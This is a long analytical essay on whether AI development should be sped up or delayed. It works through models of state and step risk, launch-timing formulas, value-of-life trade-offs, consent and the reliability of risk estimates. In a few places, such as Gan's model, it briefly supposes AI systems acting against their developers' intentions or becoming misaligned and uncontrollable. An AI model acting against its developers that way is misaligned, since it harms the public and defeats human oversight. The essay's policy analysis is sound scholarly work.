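Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands his criticism. It deals with the objection about consumption, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly, but not with his doubt about whether safety work can succeed. They assume it can by setting β above α. If β were no larger than α, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless people gave up nearly all consumption. They defend the assumption by saying that if it were false, speed would make no difference to whether civilisation survives. That is a fair defence of their claim about speed, but it isn't evidence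 that the time of perils will end.

They acknowledge that bad government policy could weaken or reverse their result, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that spending on existential safety is far below what would be justified even if people discounted the future at ordinary rates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives two reasons the risk might never start to fall. Countries might not coordinate, or the values of a transformative AI system might become fixed before anyone recognised that growth was raising the risk. Becoming richer would then not help, because people would want more safety but could no longer act on that wish.

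Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils. In the comments on Harris's summary, one reader objected that this is the main reason most people believe the hypothesis. Another replied that AI might reduce other risks without bringing them permanently close to zero. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent a century, this reader calculated, humanity would complete four more centuries on average. An AI that permanently halved the risk would raise this to nine, a large gain but far from an indefinite future. The computer engineer Wei Dai, however, found it hard to think of a danger that would still pose a 10 percent risk each century to a technologically mature civilisation with good surveillance and defences. If AI is what ends the time of perils, the case for speed depends on AI going well, and therefore on the step risk of creating it.

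### When acceleration makes things worse

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies to an acceleration that speeds up everything affecting the hazard rate equally. They also give an example in which this condition fails. Suppose the hazard rate is δ = A·x, where x now stands for safeguards that improve on a fixed schedule, x = (1 + t)^(−2), however fast technology, A, advances. If A grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2), and its total over time is finite only if k is less than 1.

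With k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. With k = 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and survival is impossible. With k = 0, technology stands still while the safeguards improve, and the chance of survival is 37 percent, the highest of the three. The rule that stagnation is fatal therefore holds only if the hazard rate stays constant when technology does. If people can keep making the world safer while they delay a dangerous technology, delay can be the safest course.

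The speed of progress doesn't affect step risk if each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, as in a model by the economist Charles Jones. People can avoid that risk only by never developing the technology. To allow for other cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level but multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ. Without any policy response, going faster lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

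Faster progress can be safer than this if policy responds well, because it gives the planner a reason to spend more on protection. But the benefit depends on protection that covers many risks at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories are running experiments. Safety equipment is different because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model exaggerates the benefits of shared protection, and that under other plausible assumptions acceleration would probably not reduce step risk.

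Trammell and Aschenbrenner revised the paper around the turn of 2026 and made its claim more guarded. In 2024 they argued that acceleration typically lowers the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. They now write about a "risk-minimizing technology growth rate", which they expect to be positive and possibly high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, beyond which they have to trade safety against wealth. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, quotes the revision's explanation of why there may be such a limit. If the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the pace of experimentation, faster growth raises step risk even as it lowers state risk. The safest speed can then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

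Suppose that at today's speed state risk contributes 0.02 to cumulative risk and step risk contributes 0.08, and that doubling the speed halves the contribution from state risk and doubles the one from step risk, while halving the speed does the reverse. Halving the speed would then make each contribution 0.04, reducing the total from 0.10 to 0.08. If today's contributions were swapped, doubling the speed would bring the same improvement. The newsletter draws a much stronger lesson, that people should express caution by steering and never by braking. That doesn't follow from the passage it quotes, since a finite safest speed means that people can go too fast.

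### Which case AI resembles

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI company and assumes that AI carries both state risk and step risk. The state risk is that a system in use acts against its developers' intentions, which it has more chances to do the longer people use it. The step risk comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and in the model it depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast. Slowing down therefore helps only if researchers use the time to make later systems safer. In Gan's scenario, which draws on the AI Futures Project's judgments, if safety research is productive enough, a policy that puts it first leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

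Faster AI progress also fits poorly with the balanced acceleration in the economists' first result. Training a stronger model sooner does not by itself give legislatures, treaty negotiators or hospital security teams more time to prepare. The original argument would apply if AI sped up their work as much as it sped up the dangers. If much of that work does not speed up, AI is more like the example with fixed safeguards. Step risk also rises with speed if companies racing through several generations of models have less time to examine each one. The mathematics therefore supports broad economic and scientific progress better than it supports a faster race to more capable AI.

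A forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, raises a related objection. The hazard rate may be low today but peak very high when people create advanced AI, and the writer suspects that rushing through would then no longer be safer. In the simplest model it still would be, because a higher peak gives people more reason to pass it quickly. The objection works if people can lower the peak before they reach it. The writer suggests doing so by spending a larger share of resources on safety while growth continues at its usual rate, and says most people worried about existential risk were asking for that sort of change more than for slower growth.

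*Safe Stasis Fallacy* accepts that standing still is also dangerous, but points out that society must still choose between risks. People who agree that AI would solve serious problems can still disagree about whether to accelerate, favour protective technologies or stop. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, prioritising protective technologies for even a few years could be valuable. Aschenbrenner and Trammell also distance themselves from the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, to the extent that it means society should never sacrifice much consumption for safety.

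### How long to wait before launching

For a single launch of a powerful AI system, a simpler calculation shows how much background danger it would take to justify haste. The rule goes back to Binder's 2021 model, and both Bostrom's 2026 paper and Gan build on it. Let m be the hazard rate from everything except AI. Let R be the chance that launching the system causes an existential catastrophe, and suppose that safety work reduces R by a constant proportion r each year, starting from R₀. If a successful system ends all the other dangers, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch at time t is

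P(t) = e^(−mt) · (1 − R), with R = R₀ · e^(−rt)

To find the best moment, take the logarithm, which gives −mt + ln(1 − R), and set its rate of change to zero:

−m + rR / (1 − R) = 0

The first term is the survival chance lost by waiting a little longer. The other is the proportional gain from a safer launch. Rearranging gives rR = m(1 − R), and so

R = m / (m + r)

People should wait to launch until the AI risk falls to this level, which takes a time of ln(R₀/R) / r. If the risk is already below this level, waiting only makes matters worse.

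If the background hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, the initial AI risk is 10 percent and safety work cuts that risk by 10 percent a year, then the best level of risk at launch is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. Safety work reaches that level after about 23 years. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates.

| Launch after | AI risk at launch | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
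| 0 years | 10% | 90.0% |
| 10 years | 3.7% | 95.4% |
| 23 years | 1.0% | 96.7% |
| 50 years | 0.07% | 95.1% |
| 100 years | Under 0.001% | 90.5% |

Launching immediately is about as bad as waiting a century. Launching ten years before or after the best date lowers the chance of survival by less than one percentage point.

The best delay depends heavily on the inputs. If the background hazard rate were 1 percent a year, people should launch after about one year, at an AI risk of 9 percent. At the original background rate, they should launch immediately if safety work cut the AI risk by less than about 0.9 percent a year, because waiting would reduce that risk too little to offset the background danger. If a successful AI removed only half the background danger, waiting would add only that half to the total danger over any fixed period, and the best delay would grow to about 30 years.

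The rule can also give different answers for a government and for humanity. A state that fears defeat or overthrow may put its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year, even if humanity's is a tenth of that. The state would then calculate that it should launch at nine times the risk that would be best for humanity.

Stephen McAleese made a rougher comparison in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* in 2022. He guessed that superintelligent AI created that year would have had about a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Using Ord's figures, he put the state risk from nature, nuclear weapons and environmental damage at about 0.003 percent a year. On these estimates, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added, so state risk alone gives almost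 no reason to hurry.

McAleese thinks the strongest case for speed comes from other step risks, the dangers of developing a new technology, such as engineered pathogens or something unforeseen. Having a safe superintelligent AI first might help humanity survive them. Using Ord's estimates, he put these risks at about 8 percent over the century, close to the 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly, that is about 0.08 percentage points a year, much less than the one point a year by which he expected alignment research to reduce AI risk. Delay would stop reducing overall risk if research lowered AI risk at less than about a tenth of the rate he guessed, or if the other dangers were about to arrive.

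Bringing AI forward to arrive before those technologies would also leave less time to make AI safe. McAleese prefers Bostrom's differential technological development, if countries can cooperate well enough to achieve it. He also gives a reason for speed that the timing rule leaves out. During a delay, hardware would become cheaper, until many small teams could build a superintelligent system. Developers could then race harder, with less money for safety. He suggests slowing hardware progress as well, so that the first developers remain few and visible.

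## The case that AI's benefits outweigh its risks

A person can believe that superintelligence would make human extinction more likely and still want it soon, because without it everyone alive today will eventually die of something else. Bostrom works through this argument in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. The economist Charles Jones similarly asks what chance of extinction much faster economic growth would justify. Both accept the danger is real and compare it with what people stand to gain.

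### The surgery comparison

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, while some other writers compare it to Russian roulette. His patient has advanced coronary disease and can expect to live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. An operation might kill the patient, but if it works it brings many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the odds, how much better life would be afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available.

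Bostrom compares ordinary mortality, which amounts to about 170,000 deaths a day, to a disease. He expects that superintelligence could cure diseases, reverse ageing and help countries avoid wars and pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds it. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody does.

The two claims describe different losses, though. If nobody builds superintelligence, each generation dies but another follows, whereas extinction leaves nobody. Bostrom deliberately sets that difference aside by taking a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever is chosen. His calculations include only people alive now. An impersonal view also counts the value of future people whose existence depends on the choice, and he leaves that analysis for later work.

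### How much risk a longer life would justify

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If a successful launch held everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years when x is below 97.1 percent.

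The general condition also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be a person's annual risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to an m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33.3 percent, or 66.7 percent if life also became twice as good. If it raised life expectancy to 1,400 years, doubling the quality of life would raise the threshold only from 97.1 to 98.6 percent.

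At a risk of 97 percent, the average comes to 42 years because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years slightly outweighs the near-certainty that everyone dies at once. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he meant only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to that level, not that such a risk was acceptable. He built more complicated models because this one leaves out so much.

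### When to launch

If safety work lowers the danger over time, waiting may be better than either option. Let p₀ be the risk of launching now and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Expected remaining life with a launch at time t is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the life expectancy that follows. Expected life is longest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

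R = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This timing rule is nearly the same as the one for humanity's survival, but it uses individual mortality instead of the hazard rate from dangers other than AI. In the earlier example, where an AI risk of 10 percent fell by 10 percent a year, waiting about 23 years gave humanity its best chance of survival. With individual mortality of 2.5 percent a year, Bostrom's formula favours launching at any risk below about 19 percent, so in that example people should launch now.

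Waiting the 23 years would cut the expected remaining life of a person alive today from 1,260 years to about 800, because in the model more than two fifths of the present population would die before the launch. Both calculations assume the same technology and differ only in whose survival they maximise.

Bostrom calculates the best delay for a wide range of starting risks and rates of safety progress:

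| Yearly cut in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

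Long delays are best when the initial risk is high and safety work makes slow but useful progress. If safety work achieves little, waiting gains little, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough. Launching can be very dangerous even at the best moment. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is after about nine years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 32 percent.

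The model also exaggerates how quickly people are dying. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population, compared with the 2.5 percent in the formula. The gap arises because the model gives everyone the same constant risk of death, whereas most people alive today are young enough to have a low risk for decades. The harm done by a short delay depends on how many people die during it. With a mortality rate of 0.75 percent, under the formula it is best to wait until the risk falls to about 6 percent. In the example with a 10 percent risk falling by a tenth each year, that means waiting between four and five years rather than launching now.

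### Impatience and fear of loss

The calculations so far give a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom also applies a discount rate of 3 percent a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching beats never launching therefore falls from 97 to 44 percent. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work cuts it by 1 percent a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years.

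Impatience can also favour launching sooner. If life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, an impatient person doesn't want to wait for it, and in the same example, launching immediately is again best.

Bostrom also accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. He observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He sets a standard measure of risk aversion at 0.26, which he describes as typical of the research in health economics, and this lengthens the best delays somewhat. But that is mild risk aversion. Applied directly to years of remaining life, it means a person would refuse the coin toss but accept a 39 percent chance of immediate death in return for a 61 percent chance of living twice as long. Anyone who finds that gamble reckless should want a longer delay than these tables give.

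### Fast development and a short pause

Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the real AI system and use it in their work, then diminishing returns as they use up the easier ideas.

In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 5 percent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about three and a half months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that and 2 percent from then on. The best pause before release is about nine months if the initial risk is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. If people could also choose when superintelligence arrived, they would do better in both cases to have it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, releasing it 3.7 years earlier than if they had neither hurried nor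 paused.

Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause is often 3.6 months or 1.3 years because he assumes that the two periods of rapid progress end at those points. Together they cut the risk by about half, so a system that started with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone would still have a 26 percent chance at release. If the burst of progress lasted five years instead, or never came, the best pause would be different. Nobody has yet had such a system to learn from.

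A fixed delay also makes no use of test results. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk, so one with a 20 percent chance of causing extinction passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify terrible systems but not moderately dangerous ones. Making the launch depend on the results lowers the average risk at launch by at most 3.6 percentage points across his eight scenarios. In some scenarios it slightly raises that risk, because good results lead people to launch sooner.

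He doesn't claim that governments should act directly on these numbers. A premature pause could discredit later ones, and a badly enforced one could move the work to military programmes or less careful countries. A pause could also become a permanent ban. He is more comfortable with a leading developer giving up some of its lead to make a system safer, since that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thought the leading companies were only a few months apart, which would leave little time for safety work.

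### What faster growth is worth

Longer life is only one possible benefit. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with money. In his first model, consumption grows by 10 percent for every year that people use advanced AI, compared with the 2 percent a year that Americans have been used to for a century and a half. Each year of use also carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, a figure that Jones says he made up for illustration. People should keep using AI as long as

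δ · v(c) ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts this value at about 6 for the average American, since economists commonly value a year of life at about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. With δ at 1 percent and g at 10 percent, people should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

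Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and how fast depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1 (log utility), the value of life reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction adds up to about one in three. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years, with a risk of about 2 percent.

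The difference is so large because wellbeing has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, a year of life at today's American consumption is worth 6 units of wellbeing in Jones's figures, and a year with infinite consumption is worth 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore make life only a sixth better, while extinction would take away all of it. Under log utility there is no upper limit, so a large enough increase in consumption can justify almost any risk. But if the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, people should not use AI at all, whichever of these values γ has.

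In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, but AI can also reduce mortality. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting, first if mortality stays at 1 percent a year and then if it halves, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
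|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, making people infinitely rich barely raises the risk worth taking, but doubling their lifespans raises it by more than 20 percentage points. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units". An extra century of life doesn't have the diminishing returns that make an extra million dollars worth little to someone already rich. In his model, as in Bostrom's, the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on prosperity.

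The same figures give a rough estimate of what it would be worth paying to make AI safer. Economists usually value an American life at about $10 million, so lowering a person's chance of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000, or two and a half years of average consumption. On that basis, Americans could justify giving up as much as a quarter of their consumption for ten years to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction, even if they cared only about people alive today. This is an upper limit, because each further sacrifice hurts more than the one before, and it assumes that the spending would remove the risk. Still, even people who would accept the gamble have good reason to pay to reduce the risk first.

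### If the extra centuries do not come

Bostrom's results are much weaker if superintelligence does less for health. If it raised life expectancy only to 60 years, his timing formula would favour launching at a risk of about 6 percent instead of 19 percent. A 10 percent risk that fell by a tenth each year would then justify a delay of about four years, even at the high mortality rate he assumes. He considers his own figure of 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, which cause many of the deaths among young adults.

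Bostrom acknowledges that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. He suggests that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most of them could expect to still be alive.

Critics in the online discussion complained that he never estimates how likely such treatments are, although he models the progress of safety research in detail. He replied that he would welcome progress on longevity, but that it has been slow and the treatments would be hard to deliver to the whole world. Less advanced AI might speed up that progress, which he took as another reason to pause late rather than early. His reply doesn't answer the criticism, because a person who sees a fair chance of anti-ageing drugs within 30 years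 has less to lose by waiting than is assumed in any of the main tables.

The models also treat death as the worst outcome. A future in which a few people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude might be worse than extinction for those living in it, and including it in the models would lower the acceptable risk. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the models' thresholds for the chance of extinction.

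### People who do not exist yet

On an impersonal view, most of the harm of extinction is the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Bostrom himself made this argument famous. In his summary of his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", he says that even very long delays in technology can be best from an impersonal standpoint if they lower existential risk. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, each percentage point of extinction risk reduces its expected future by ten million years, so a delay of a few decades looks trivial.

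Haggstrom finds the change of focus striking, and recalls a later calculation by Bostrom that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. He calls the sentence setting aside future generations a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions while the paper still encourages people to act on them. The paper states its assumption clearly and says it supports no particular policy. But it ends with practical advice on how fast to go, and people can easily repeat the surgery comparison without the assumption it depends on.

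An impersonal view doesn't always favour caution. Jones's second model includes future generations. In this model, caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent. Jones uses a simpler case to explain why longer lives make such a difference. If the same number of people are born every year and each lives twice as long, the population is always twice as large, and someone who values the total would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for this.

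This result assumes that the only choice is between adopting AI at once and never adopting it. If safety work can lower the risk first, a humanity that will survive for a long time loses little by getting longer lifespans a few decades later. Jones leaves safety work out of his models and says it may be best to delay AI until the risk cannot be lowered further.

A purely person-affecting view also leaves out much of what living people want. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model of how the risk of death affects people's patience. In the model, entirely selfish people see their own death and human extinction as the same threat. For people who care about their children, having children partly makes up for their own mortality, because the children live on, but it does not protect against extinction.

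Bostrom thinks affection between relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents. This argument covers affection among people already alive, but not a parent's wish to have descendants or anyone's wish that humanity should continue. When critics raised this online, he agreed that people have such wishes and said he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thought it deserved consideration as one part of a more complicated morality, and argued that governments in practice give little weight to people in the far future. That describes most government budgets reasonably well, but it doesn't show that governments are right to give those people so little weight.

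Even modest concern for later generations changes the advice a good deal. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, self-interested people would launch after about nine years, at a risk of 19 percent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected remaining life for the sake of everyone who might come later, they could wait about ten more years and launch at a risk of about 6 percent.

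### Who gains and who decides

The best launch date also differs among people alive today. If the risk is again 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should want a launch in about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost thirteen years. A date calculated from an average life expectancy of 40 years suits neither of them.

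Bostrom thinks fairness favours launching AI earlier. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and may not live to see a safer launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should set an earlier date. Jones likewise expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to gamble on much higher living standards.

Bostrom rejects the objection that the old have already had a full life and that the young have the stronger claim to reach seventy. He suspects that extra years look unattractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

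Bostrom's argument from fairness assumes that the poor would receive the treatments. Suppose that only a tenth of people gained a life expectancy of 1,400 years and everyone else's stayed at 40. The average would be 176 years, and launching would raise the average at any risk below 77 percent, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any years. Bostrom says that which countries and companies would benefit most is outside the scope of his paper. The answer matters to his conclusion because a poor person with no prospect of treatment has no reason to want an early launch.

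The surgery comparison fails most clearly on consent, because a surgeon asks the patient, whereas the developer of a superintelligence would be operating on everyone. Haggstrom, who objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. He also doubts the models' assumptions about what people want. If asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most people would, he expects, reject the question itself. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to launch anyway on the grounds that they must be confused about their own interests.

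Defenders of an early launch can reply that delay also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. A 75-year-old who wants to take the chance may die while a younger majority waits. The old and the ill therefore have a claim to be heard, but that doesn't entitle a company to decide for everyone.

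## The case that the estimates are too weak to set policy

Anyone deciding when to launch a powerful AI system needs an estimate of the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. In Bostrom's model, changing that estimate can change the best choice from launching at once to waiting for years. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody knows the chance well enough for a government to act on it.

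They object to governments using the forecasts to restrict people's freedom. They accept that catastrophe is possible, and they don't object to forecasting as research or as a help to private companies. A ban on open models, which anyone can download and modify, would restrict firms and researchers who wanted to use them, and the government would owe those people a justification. An expert estimate of 10 percent doesn't justify the ban unless the experts can explain how they arrived at it.

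### What could justify a number

An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk with the records of similar drivers. Defining "similar" differently might change the estimate by 20 percent, a margin insurers can accept. Extinction by AI has no such reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these has much bearing on whether developers will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

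A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI forecasters guess how much computation the human brain performs and assume that an equally capable machine would need about as much. Even if they are right, this doesn't show whether people could control the machine.

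Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past success is not enough to make a forecaster trustworthy on catastrophic risks, since a good record on elections is no reason to believe someone who predicts an alien landing. They add that ordinary scoring hardly detects people who exaggerate rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But their forecasts differ only for events with a true probability below 1 percent, and the resulting difference in scores is small compared with the effect of luck. To be 95 percent sure that the first would score better, one would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of grading forecasts, and about a trillion under another rule, the Brier score.

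Those numbers are for two forecasters who predict different events. If they answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a probability below 1 percent, about a thousand would be enough. So people could test forecasters on rare events better than the essay suggests, but they still couldn't be sure that the skill carried over to forecasts about AI.

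The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of a range. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimation too, but set them aside because they think those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. That may be a fair rule for a political argument, but it doesn't help determine how large the risk is.

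### How estimates come to differ so much

In one survey, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal suggests several causes of this ten-billionfold spread.

Even a large body of evidence can cover only events far smaller than extinction. Using data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, researchers found a regular trend in how often attacks happen at each death toll. titotal extended this trend to the death of the whole human race and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. But the data cover death tolls across only three powers of ten, and the trend has to hold for another seven. If it bent very slightly downwards, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower.

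The wording of a question can also change the answer greatly. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for a percentage, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up survey, it gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million. These answers differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 700.

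People can also give a high probability because they think it is the modest choice. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might think it arrogant to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years below 5 percent. According to titotal, the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Breaking a problem into stages doesn't necessarily improve an estimate. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. In titotal's view, the most likely mistake was overlooking that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. Cappelen and colleagues' estimates of AI risk, which multiply the chances that several safeguards fail, are open to the same kind of error. Multiplying also compounds errors, so if six numbers are each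 twice as high as they should be, their product is 64 times too high.

These errors can make an estimate too low or too high, so they are not evidence that the risk is small. But they make it hard to treat a survey's middle estimate as a measurement, especially if some respondents got their numbers from one another.

Even an accurate probability of catastrophe would not be enough to set policy, because a government would also need to know how much a policy would lower the risk. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that climate analysts can compare a policy with a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no equally clear baseline, since companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, to have a product worth selling.

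### Time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They make it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue that a better model changes little until companies build products with it, people use those products and organisations rearrange their work around them.

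Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help predict an illness the doctor has not yet recognised. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this help explain why institutions still mostly rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods when making consequential decisions about people.

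Adoption figures can mislead when they don't measure how much people use a technology. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. *AI anxiety*, a newsletter article on the economics of AI, reports that fewer than one in five US business establishments used AI in early 2026.

Firms also have to spend before they benefit. Large, heavily regulated organisations need to invest in data systems, redesign their processes and retrain their staff. *AI anxiety* points out that this spending can lower measured output before the gains appear.

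All this is good evidence against sudden change across the whole economy, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe, which a single system or group of users might be enough to cause.

### Resilience and rules for use

Because the probabilities are so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help across many possible futures. They class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could help settle whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend more research on AI risks, openness from developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

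Kapoor and Narayanan mainly propose resilience, the ability to limit damage whatever its source. An AI model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would focus mainly on email filters, secure browsers and training for recipients. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) extends the approach to biology and computer security. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. Hospitals, schools and power grids can use AI to find their own weaknesses, and rewards for reporting bugs can cover more than technology companies' products. Most of these measures would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

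They would also have each industry's existing regulators oversee particular uses of AI. Their best example is self-driving cars. Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, then lost its licence and fell behind, so caution was better for business. They admit that social media went worse, partly because it is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a harm than that a car did.

They object to controlling who can build or obtain powerful AI mainly because they think the controls would not last. The methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so they expect restrictions to gain a few months at most unless governments keep tightening them. If a few companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model could also affect every application built on it. Still, they regard chip export controls as a modest measure and think testing models before release could give defenders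 time to prepare.

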